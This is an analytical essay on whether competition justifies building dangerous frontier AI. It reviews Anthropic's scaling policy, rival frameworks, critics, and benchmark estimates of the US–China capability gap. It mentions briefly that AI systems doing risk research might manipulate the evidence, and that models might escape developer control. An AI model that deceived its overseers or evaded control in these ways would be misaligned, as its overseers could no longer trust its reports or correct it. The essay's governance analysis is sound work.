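# Testing the claim that others will build dangerous AI anyway

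## What the claim says and who relies on it

A handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. People who run these companies warn that coming models could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control, and they keep building them. They often give competition as one reason. If a careful developer refuses to build a dangerous system, they argue, a less careful one will build it instead, and the refusal will have achieved nothing. Governments reason the same way about other governments. Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, rejects a halt to AI development partly for this reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes, "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

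The claim is that if the leader holds back, a less careful rival will soon build the same dangerous system anyway, so holding back makes nobody safer. The leader is the company or country that has the most capable systems and is deciding whether to hold back. A rival is any other developer or country that might build a comparable system. Holding back, or restraint, means any choice by the leader not to go ahead: pausing, slowing research, keeping a finished model from the public, or declining to act on an AI's plan.

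An assessor can check whether somebody else would do a harmful thing if one party declined to, how soon, and with what result, because these are questions of fact. Whether the prospect of somebody else doing it makes it acceptable for that party to do it is an ethical question.

### The four premises

The claim needs all of the following to be true:

1. A rival is close enough to build a comparable system soon.
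2. The leader's restraint would not slow that rival much.
3. The rival would be less safe than the leader.
4. The leader's going first stops the rival, or makes the rival's system less dangerous.

People who make the claim tend to argue for the first three and take the last for granted. A small calculation shows how much the claim depends on the last. Let *a* be the chance that the leader's own system causes a catastrophe if the leader goes ahead. Let *b* be the chance that the rival's system causes one if the leader holds back, and *c* the chance that the rival's system causes one if the leader goes ahead. When these chances are small, the total risk is about *a* + *c* if the leader goes ahead and *b* if it holds back. Going ahead is safer only when *a* is smaller than *b* − *c*.

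A close, independent and careless rival makes *b* large but does not by itself make *c* small. Suppose the leader is more careful than the rival, with *a* at 4% and *b* at 10%. If the leader's success keeps the rival from ever building its system, *c* is zero and going ahead cuts the total risk from 10% to 4%. If the rival builds its system regardless, *c* stays at 10% and going ahead raises the total risk to about 14%.

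Going first could lower the danger from a rival in several ways. Amodei expects well-made AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built ones. He also describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts recruits and customers and so pushes its competitors to copy it. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, which is the simplest form of the fourth premise. He concedes that a company in front pulls the others toward better practices more strongly but also accelerates the field. A leader that speeds up its rivals may bring forward the dangerous system it hopes to forestall.

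In a weaker version of the claim, which does not need the fourth premise, the leader argues only that its own system adds little to the danger others already impose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls this marginal risk analysis and defines it as arguing that the company's own risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable assumes the second premise, because part of the risk would be avoidable if the leader's restraint slowed its rivals.

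The weaker version also fits some dangers better than others. A would-be poisoner who can get the same help from a rival's model gains little from the leader's, so the two risks largely overlap. But a model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous whether or not a rival's model does the same, so the leader's *a* adds to whatever risk the rival contributes.

### Who refuses, and which rival

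Who the "others" are depends on who holds back. If one company pauses, every other developer can carry on, and the nearest of them is probably in the same country. If a law stops all the companies in a country, careless and careful alike, the only rivals left are foreign.

| Who holds back | Who can still go ahead | What the claim then depends on |
|---|---|---|
| One company | All other developers, at home and abroad | How close and how careful the other companies are |
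| All companies in one country | Foreign developers | How far behind the foreign developers are, and whether they would slow down too |
| All countries with capable developers | Anyone who evades the agreement | Whether the parties can detect and stop evasion |

Speakers often shift from one row to another. In its written policy, Anthropic makes the argument about a single developer that pauses while others continue, whereas Amodei's remark about authoritarian states concerns the second row. Zvi Mowshowitz, who comments on AI policy as thezvi, pointed out this ambiguity in December 2026 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He wrote that the objection to a pause "appears to refer to pausing American efforts, or Anthropic efforts" without China doing the same, and asked Amodei to state whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. Someone who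 answers yes objects to pausing alone, while someone who answers no is relying on reasons other than rivals' behaviour, such as the benefits of AI.

An assessor also has to consider each rival separately. Suppose one company trails the leader by two months and takes similar precautions, while another trails by eighteen months and takes hardly any. Neither rival is both close behind and reckless, so it would be a mistake to describe "others" that way. If the leader stops, the two-month rival takes the lead, and one careful company replaces another. The reckless rival matters only if the pause lasts long enough for it to catch up, or if the careful rival also stops.

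How long a developer holds back therefore matters as much as whether it does. Amodei rejects a pause and in the same essay argues for slowing down. In thezvi's account of the essay, Amodei reconciles the two by holding that the United States has other means of restraining China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic then put off the early training of its next model from November to January and stopped the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A six-week delay is consistent with believing that a rival is six months behind. An indefinite halt by one company is a different matter, and evidence against one kind of restraint may not count against the other.

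### Training, release, and plans that nobody can check

People make the claim at three points in the life of an AI system. The first is the decision to train a model at all. At that point, it matters when a rival could train a comparable model and what the leader would do before then.

The claim is also made about releasing a model that already exists, on the grounds that customers and criminals alike will soon have an equivalent from someone else. A developer that withholds a model from the public may still run it internally, including to do research on the next model. An assessor should therefore ask whether the leader is proposing to give up public release or internal use. Scripps News reported that Anthropic's measures of November 2026 limited both, pausing general release and introducing a 14-day wait before the company uses a newly trained AI for research on future models.

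The last setting is still mostly hypothetical. An AI far more capable than its operators might propose a design for its successor or a defence against a foreign weapon, and the operators might be unable to check whether the plan is safe. Normally, cautious operators would act only if they were very confident that it was. Someone who believes that a rival is about to act on its own AI's plan has a reason to accept less confidence. If refusing leaves a 10% chance that the rival causes a disaster, a plan with a 92% chance of being safe can look like an improvement, provided that acting on it forestalls the rival. How much the claim lowers the required confidence depends on the same four premises.

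Anthropic describes a similar situation in its policy. It warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a company's risk assessments, they might also manipulate the evidence, so it recommends that analysts apply "very high evidentiary standards". This is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following if other companies don't. So the pressure to lower the standard of proof could come when the evidence is least trustworthy.

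### How the claim entered Anthropic's policy

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It required the company to have matching safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Readers took this to mean that the company would pause if it could not meet the standard.

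Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) already included the claim about rivals, as an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund trace how that exception widened. They write that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

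Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic started with a high level of safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match it. Under Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, it starts at a lower level and adopts the stronger measures only if others do so too or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place.

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, one that no single party can solve by acting well alone. The company argues that the overall risk depends on all developers. It says that if one paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developers could no longer study safety at the frontier or do the public much good.

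That passage contains all four premises. Other developers move forward, which implies that they are close and that the pause does not slow them. Their protections are weak, and the careful developer does some good at the front that it could not do from behind. Anthropic acknowledges that this is a possibility. It says the outcome "could" be a less safe world and the situation "has not yet arisen", though it thinks the situation is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic does not support this forecast with any measurement of the gap between itself and other developers.

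In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) also gives three reasons that have little to do with rivals. First, the danger thresholds turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not settle whether the risk was high. Second, the US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the strictest safeguards might be more than any one company can achieve, such as a level of protection against theft that RAND, an American research institute, calls "currently not possible". These are reasons to think the old promise was badly designed, and they would apply even to a company with no competitors, so a critic who refuted the claim about rivals would still have to answer them.

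### The three scenarios of Appendix A

Appendix A of the policy contains what remains of the old commitment to delay. It sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, each defined by what Anthropic knows about its competitors. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, describes them as follows.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must know | Standard | What Anthropic undertakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon develop one | "Clear evidence" about competitors | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
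| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | "Strong evidence" | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

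Anthropic uses "highly capable" only for models that could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or for a period in which AI-driven research doubles the pace of progress. Neither of the commitments to delay applies below that level.

The first scenario commits Anthropic to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and that evidence is hard to get because competitors keep their unreleased models secret. The standard for ending a delay is much lower, since Anthropic only has to stop believing that it has a significant lead. The policy gives no figure in months for "soon" or "significant". Because the commitment ends when the lead does, the longest delay it can produce is roughly the length of the lead. The capability gap (how many months a rival trails the leader) is therefore the quantity that matters most.

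The second scenario requires strong evidence about *all* competitors at or near the threshold, so one secretive or careless company is enough to keep it from applying. It is doubtful that outsiders can know a rival's safety practices that well. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

Anthropic has made no specific promise about what it will do if a strong competitor has weaker safety measures and Anthropic has no significant lead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that this case "didn't make the chart above at all, and is the most likely scenario", and he presumes that in practice the company will proceed. This is the case that the claim about rivals describes. Anthropic's promises to wait cover cases where the claim is plainly false, either because no competitor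 is close or because every close competitor is careful.

Anthropic says in the appendix that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover, and Anthropic (2026) had already explained in April, with Version 3.1, that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. The six-week delay of November 2026, which Anthropic had not promised, looks like a use of that freedom. Scripps News reported that Amodei presented the delay as a proactive step rather than a response to a particular danger.

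Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, ordinarily make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, must also approve the Risk Report, which explains Anthropic's reasoning. When industry-wide risk is high and the company relies on a comparison with competitors, Anthropic commits to describing in that report what it knows of their capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its judgment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it did to press for regulation. Outside assessors can test these statements, but no outsider has a vote on the decision. External review is required only when the report covers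 a highly capable model and the public version leaves out a great deal, or when the Trust asks for it.

### The clauses of other developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all addressed the conduct of other developers in the frameworks they published in early 2025, but in quite different ways.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is the closest to Anthropic's older exception. Under it, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. An assessor can check most of these conditions because they depend on an event that has already happened.

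Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 ties the company's safeguards more loosely to what other developers do. The company recommends certain measures to the industry as a whole because, it says, they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them, and it adds that its own adoption may depend on what the others do. It sets no standard of evidence for deciding that others have failed to adopt them. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also of February 2025, includes the comparison with what is available elsewhere in its definition of danger. Meta asks whether a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophic outcome, so a capability that people can already get elsewhere counts for less from the start, and the company doesn't need to invoke an exception.

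OpenAI's clause applies after a rival has acted, while Anthropic's present policy rests on a prediction of what rivals will do. Such a prediction is easier to get wrong, and harder for an outsider to dispute, than a claim about what a rival has already done.

### Karnofsky's defence and the critics

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Version 3.0, has defended it at length. He thinks Anthropic does not know enough about the future to choose binding commitments well and may regret the ones it makes. He accepts that a pause by Anthropic alone could be right in some circumstances and has written down what they might be, but he will not commit the company in advance to pausing in them. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (a companion post under the same title) quotes him as writing that the situation might be different if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear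 power. Without that will, he fears, "overreaching" can have serious downsides.

He and Anthropic also point to a perverse incentive in the old policy. A finding that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a motive not to make that finding. This concern is serious, but it also applies to a policy that lets a company proceed whenever its rivals are reckless, because the company then has a motive to find them reckless.

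Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put the competitive argument more bluntly to *TIME*. In the remarks that thezvi reproduces, he sees no sense in stopping if competitors continue and Anthropic is "not actually contributing any additional risk". This is the weaker version of the claim because it treats the hardest part, that the company adds no risk, as a condition.

Mowshowitz agrees that abandoning the promise openly was better than quietly breaking it later, but he objects that the new reasoning can justify almost anything. He expects "you should see the other guy" to become a nearly universal excuse for going forward whenever stopping is expensive. He notes that the old exception applied only after another developer had reached a threshold, whereas Anthropic is now willing to get there first. He also expects the change to leave other companies less willing to make sacrifices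 for safety. If he is right, the claim is partly self-fulfilling, because each developer that cites its rivals' conduct gives those rivals another reason to press on. Mowshowitz has promised to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at real cost. Amodei did describe the recent delays as costly, though six weeks is a modest test of Anthropic's willingness to pause.

Thezvi also asks who decides whether a company has made the "strong argument" for safety that Anthropic wants from everyone. Presumably each company judges its own, and he would not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to do so.

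Williams and Freund started out rather negative and became more favourable. They think the collective action problem is real, and they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused anyway. They prefer an honest revision to keeping the promise and falling behind, or to keeping it and then invoking the exception. Invoking the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its marginal contribution to risk was small even when it was not. I think their reasoning also supports an objection to the new policy, because the same temptation remains wherever a Risk Report relies on marginal risk.

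Williams and Freund have two worries. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and some may treat the revision as permission to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. The second worry is that Anthropic is being inconsistent. If no developer can hold back alone, the remedy is a rule that binds all of them, and in early 2026 Williams and Freund found that Anthropic was doing less to obtain one than its own reasoning implied it should. Amodei's November essay partly addresses their criticism. It proposes legislation with mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a governed pace for frontier development. Such a law would bind the other American companies, so Anthropic could no longer cite them as a reason not to hold back, but it could still cite foreign ones.

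## Measuring the capability gap between released models

The claim's first premise is that a rival is close enough to build a comparable system soon. Where both sides have released models, an assessor can test this by comparing their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for AI models. The gap is most useful when expressed in months, because the leader needs to know how long it could hold back before losing its place. A rival that trails by ten points might catch up in a few months or in two years, depending on how fast scores are rising.

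The most convenient scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculates it by estimating the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark that best fit all the known scores. This makes it possible to compare two models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 when it came out in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top score on 1 September 2026, at 162.5.

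### Counting back from the rival's best score

The gap on a given day takes three steps to compute:

1. Take the highest score among the rival's released models.
2. Find the last day on which the leader's best released model scored no higher than that.
3. Count the time from then until now.

Epoch AI measured the gap between American and Chinese models for every day since 2023 on which both countries had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It treated scores within one ECI point of each other as equal. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4, which had been released 14 months earlier.

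That analysis stops in December 2025, but anyone can repeat it with the scores that Epoch AI published as of 1 September 2026. The best Chinese model on that date was Kimi K3, which the start-up Moonshot announced on 16 July with a score of 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had reached 156.2 on 5 February, and its GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 on 5 March. The best American model was therefore more than a point above Kimi K3's score from 5 March onwards, 133 days (4.4 months) before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.

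The measured gap depends heavily on the date chosen. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and the gap was 7.1 months. Kimi K3 cut it to 4.4 months overnight. No better Chinese model followed that summer, so by 1 September the gap had grown back to 5.9 months. A commentator who measures the gap in the week of a big Chinese release will therefore find it near its smallest. From 1 January to 1 September, the daily gap averaged six months, a little less than the long-run average of seven, and ranged from 4.4 to 7.7 months.

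Small differences in score can also change the measured gap substantially. Kimi K3 scored 1.2 points below GPT-5.4 Pro. With another quarter of a point, it would have been close enough to count as equal, and the gap on its release day would have been 2.8 months. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the American scores are held fixed, that range corresponds to gaps from 5.3 months down to 2.8. The estimate is therefore too imprecise to support a decision that depends on whether the gap is four months or five.

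One way to make the measured gap less sensitive to a single release is to draw a smooth trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put the gap for Kimi K3 at 6.1 months using trend lines, and at 4.4 to 5.3 months counting from the American models just above and just below it. Trend lines are slow to reflect a real change of pace, so if Kimi K3 marks the start of faster Chinese progress, the lower estimate will be the more accurate one.

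All of these numbers are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the leader had what the rival has now, but the claim about rivals concerns how long the rival will need to reach what the leader has now. The two are equal only if both sides keep improving at the same pace. A backward-looking gap does not change when the leader releases a much better model, because the date when the leader reached the rival's current level stays the same. scaling01 therefore also projected when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. The projected date was March 2027, a gap of 11 months. Projections from the separate trends of Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, gave gaps of between eight and nine months. These forecasts are probably somewhat too long, because they used a preliminary score for Kimi K3 that was nearly two points below the later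 one. They still suggest that a leader with a new and unusually strong model may have more time than the backward-looking gap implies.

### Why eight points came out as four months

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Closed models are available only through their developers. Epoch AI compared the two groups from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It found that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by four months on average and by 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (90% interval 7 to 11), about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier analysis had found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

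Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so by 2026 comparing open and closed models means comparing many of the same models as comparing China and the United States. The two comparisons overlapped less in July 2024, when the strongest open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an American model well ahead of anything from China.

The figures of four months and 8 points seem inconsistent. Epoch finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a gain of 8 points takes almost seven months, and even at 15 points a year it takes more than six.

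Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch defines catching up. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch repeatedly resamples its benchmark results at random, with some results appearing twice and others dropping out, and recalculates every model's score each time. Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these samples. A model that is probably worse can therefore pass, as long as the evidence does not rule out that it is as good. When Epoch required the open-weight model's central score to be strictly higher, the average gap rose from four months to six.

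The rest of the difference arises because capability rises in jumps, as new models are released. Dividing the gap in points by a yearly rate assumes that the leader improves smoothly. A smooth line would cross the rival's level before the release of the model that passes it, but the count starts only on the release date. The counted gap is therefore somewhat shorter than the one implied by the yearly rate.

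Which rule to use depends on what an assessor has to show. The four-month figure is better for network defenders estimating how soon criminals might have today's capabilities, because they need to prepare for the early end of the range. Six months is a fairer estimate of how much time a leader's restraint would gain, because the four-month figure resolves every doubt in the rival's favor. Anthropic's "clear evidence" standard works much like the 5% rule, since the company has to be able to rule out that a competitor is close.

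Kimi K3 has since narrowed the gap in points. On 1 September it was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5, which is 4.4 months of progress at 14 points a year.

### What government testers found

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. The method resembles Epoch's but uses results on individual tasks. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), and CAISI chose the values of θ and δ that best fit the results. It gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated capability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had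 released about eight months before.

Epoch's scores give a similar lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, placing it just below GPT-5, which was released 8.5 months earlier. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before DeepSeek's model, scored 151.0 to its 149.2 and trailed the American frontier by only five months. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so the order could be wrong, and CAISI's trend lines also show the Chinese frontier roughly eight months behind. Still, CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, so a model it had not evaluated could have been better. An assessor who has a lag for a single model should check that the model was the rival's best.

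Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models of spring 2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, each needing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched models that were four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the simulated attack than a model released seven months earlier that had never been among the best at cyber tasks.

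AISI regards the network attack as weaker evidence because it has few tests of that kind. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task. But the network attack is more relevant to the claim about rivals, since long autonomous attacks are closer than short exercises to what people fear. AISI also warns that the narrower gap does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

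| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese against US models, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI's scores, same method | Chinese against US models, January to 1 September 2026 | 6 months on average (4.4 to 7.7) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight against closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against US models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
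| AISI | Open-weight against closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |

These estimates are closer to one another than the public argument suggests. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the U.S. lead at six to nine months in June 2026. A month later, after Kimi K3 appeared, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That headline was based largely on rankings by Arena, a service that also supplied the best-known evidence that the gap had closed.

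### What 39 Arena points are worth

People who say China has effectively caught up usually cite Stanford University's *2026 AI Index Report*. The report puts the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) describes the gap as "largely closed".

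The percentage comes from Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464.

This division is a mistake because the Arena scale has no true zero. Only differences between scores are meaningful, just as 20°C is 10 degrees warmer than 10°C but not twice as hot. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would leave Arena's predictions unchanged but shrink the percentage gap to 1.6%, while subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 8.4%.

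The difference in scores predicts how often people prefer one model to the other. On this kind of scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, a convention that CAISI also uses for its cyber scores. For a lead of *d* points, the chance that the leader's answer wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). With *d* = 39, the odds are about 1.25 to one, so voters prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, leaving ties aside, which is a modest advantage. The result also depends on what people ask, and most everyday questions are too easy to show which of two strong models could carry out a long research project or a cyberattack.

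The news reports compare the 2.7% with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Those older figures are differences in the share of benchmark questions answered correctly, which is a different unit, so the comparison doesn't show that the gap collapsed.

Converting 39 points into months requires knowing how fast the leading score rises. According to a machine-generated summary of the report on Caixin Global's page, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had 1,400 points in February 2025 and trailed the American leader by 0.4%. If that is right, the top score rose by about 97 points in the following 13 months, and 39 points amount to roughly five months. The source is poor and the conversion is rough, but the gap that Stanford's readers thought had vanished is quite possibly the same one that Epoch measures at about six months.

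### Saturated tests, tuned models and uneven skills

When two models both solve nearly every task in a benchmark, their scores can't differ by much, even if their abilities do. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics tests, and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored between 96% and 100%. On PortBench, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Across all the tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high as DeepSeek V4 Pro's. A plain average that includes many saturated tests, like the mathematics ones, will therefore understate the gap. Methods that estimate the difficulty of each task, as Epoch's and CAISI's do, reduce this problem, but they still need some tasks hard enough to distinguish the best models.

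Developers can also choose the tests they are judged on, or train for them. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked as good as American models about two months old. CAISI found a lag of eight months on a list of tests it had fixed before seeing any results. Two of those tests were not public, so DeepSeek could not easily have prepared for them. The two estimates for the same model differ by six months, which is as large as the whole gap that people are arguing about. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and suspects that their developers optimize more for the public ones, so its own estimate of the lag is probably too short.

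A developer can publish a flattering list of benchmark results without cheating. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or the use of tools in multi-step tasks, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. For the same week, scaling01 put Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the Americans on the ECI, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, a popular ranking that gives more than half its weight to such multi-step tasks and short programming problems.

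Models are stronger at some tasks than others. Kimi K3 ranked first for building attractive web pages, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 trailed American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws. CAISI's early estimate of its cyber ability uses a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

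The claim about rivals concerns dangerous systems, and skill at web design has little to do with that. An assessor should use the gap in the skill that makes the leader's model dangerous if someone has measured it, and a general index if not. The AISI figures serve this purpose fairly well for cyberattacks. None of the estimates here isolates the ability to help make a biological weapon, and AISI expressly warns against applying its cyber result to other fields.

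The ECI and the other measures also cover only released models. Leading developers sometimes hold back their strongest models, and computing power affects how quickly each side can produce its next model.

### The gap between American companies

The gap in months between American and Chinese models is little help in predicting what would happen if one American company paused alone. Epoch's scores can also be used to compare American companies with each other.

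From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models in turn took the top ECI score. The median one kept it for 48 days, or about seven weeks. In eight of those cases, an OpenAI model replaced another OpenAI model. The lead passed from one company to another nine times, among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a company's median spell at the top lasted about 11 weeks. OpenAI held the top score for roughly four-fifths of the period.

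Even so, OpenAI was rarely far ahead. The more telling number is how long it took another American company to come within one point of each major OpenAI model:

| OpenAI model | Company that drew level | Days |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | Anthropic | 69 |
| o3 (April 2025) | xAI | 84 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Google | 103 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | Anthropic | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | Anthropic | 84 |
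| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | Anthropic | 47 |

The three other companies needed between seven and fifteen weeks. There is no sign in these six cases that the interval is getting longer.

On 1 September 2026 the field looked as follows, with months counted by Epoch's one-point rule.

| Company | Best released model | ECI | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – |
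| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.8 |

Four companies share the figure of 5.9 months because their scores all fall on the same step of the staircase, so the scores in points distinguish them better than the months do. Most scores have margins of error of two points or more, which makes the order within the lower group uncertain, but the gap between that group and the top two is much less uncertain.

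### What this means for one company's pause

For a company acting alone, the first premise is usually true. Suppose Anthropic had decided in June 2026 not to release Claude Fable 5. The public would still have had GPT-5.5 Pro, which was less than a point weaker and had been on sale for nearly seven weeks. If OpenAI had withheld one of its record-setting models, another American company would have offered something about as good within two or three months. Judging by released models, a pause by one company mostly changes which company is ahead, and it delays a given capability by weeks.

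In its policy, Anthropic promises to delay for as long as it has a significant lead. Judged by public scores, such a lead would rarely last more than about three months, and Anthropic had no significant lead over OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November is slightly shorter than the median time a model stays in first place. Anthropic could lose first place because of the delay, but it is unlikely to fall out of the leading group.

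If OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped together in the summer of 2026, the next-best released models would have been five to seven points behind. That gap equals four to six months of progress at the recent pace, assuming the companies behind those models carried on as before. Half of the six companies in that group are Chinese, and the strongest of these, Moonshot, scored about the same as Google. Because Google, xAI and Meta had no clear lead over Moonshot, a law that stopped every American developer would have faced nearly the same gap as an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic alone.

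## Adjusting the gap for computing power and unreleased models

A model's release date can be months after its developer first had it. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, OpenAI and Anthropic often run their most capable models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. In December 2026 the newsletter therefore added two months, its author's personal estimate, to Epoch AI's figure of a seven-month average lag for Chinese models.

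The correction is the difference between two waiting times:

gap between models as built = gap between releases + leader's wait − rival's wait

A two-month correction would be right if American companies waited three months before releasing their models and Chinese companies waited one. If both waited equally long, the correction would be zero.

Whether to adjust the gap for unreleased models depends on the danger. Release dates are the right measure for misuse by the public, but not for loss of control or AI-driven research, which can begin as soon as the developer runs the model.

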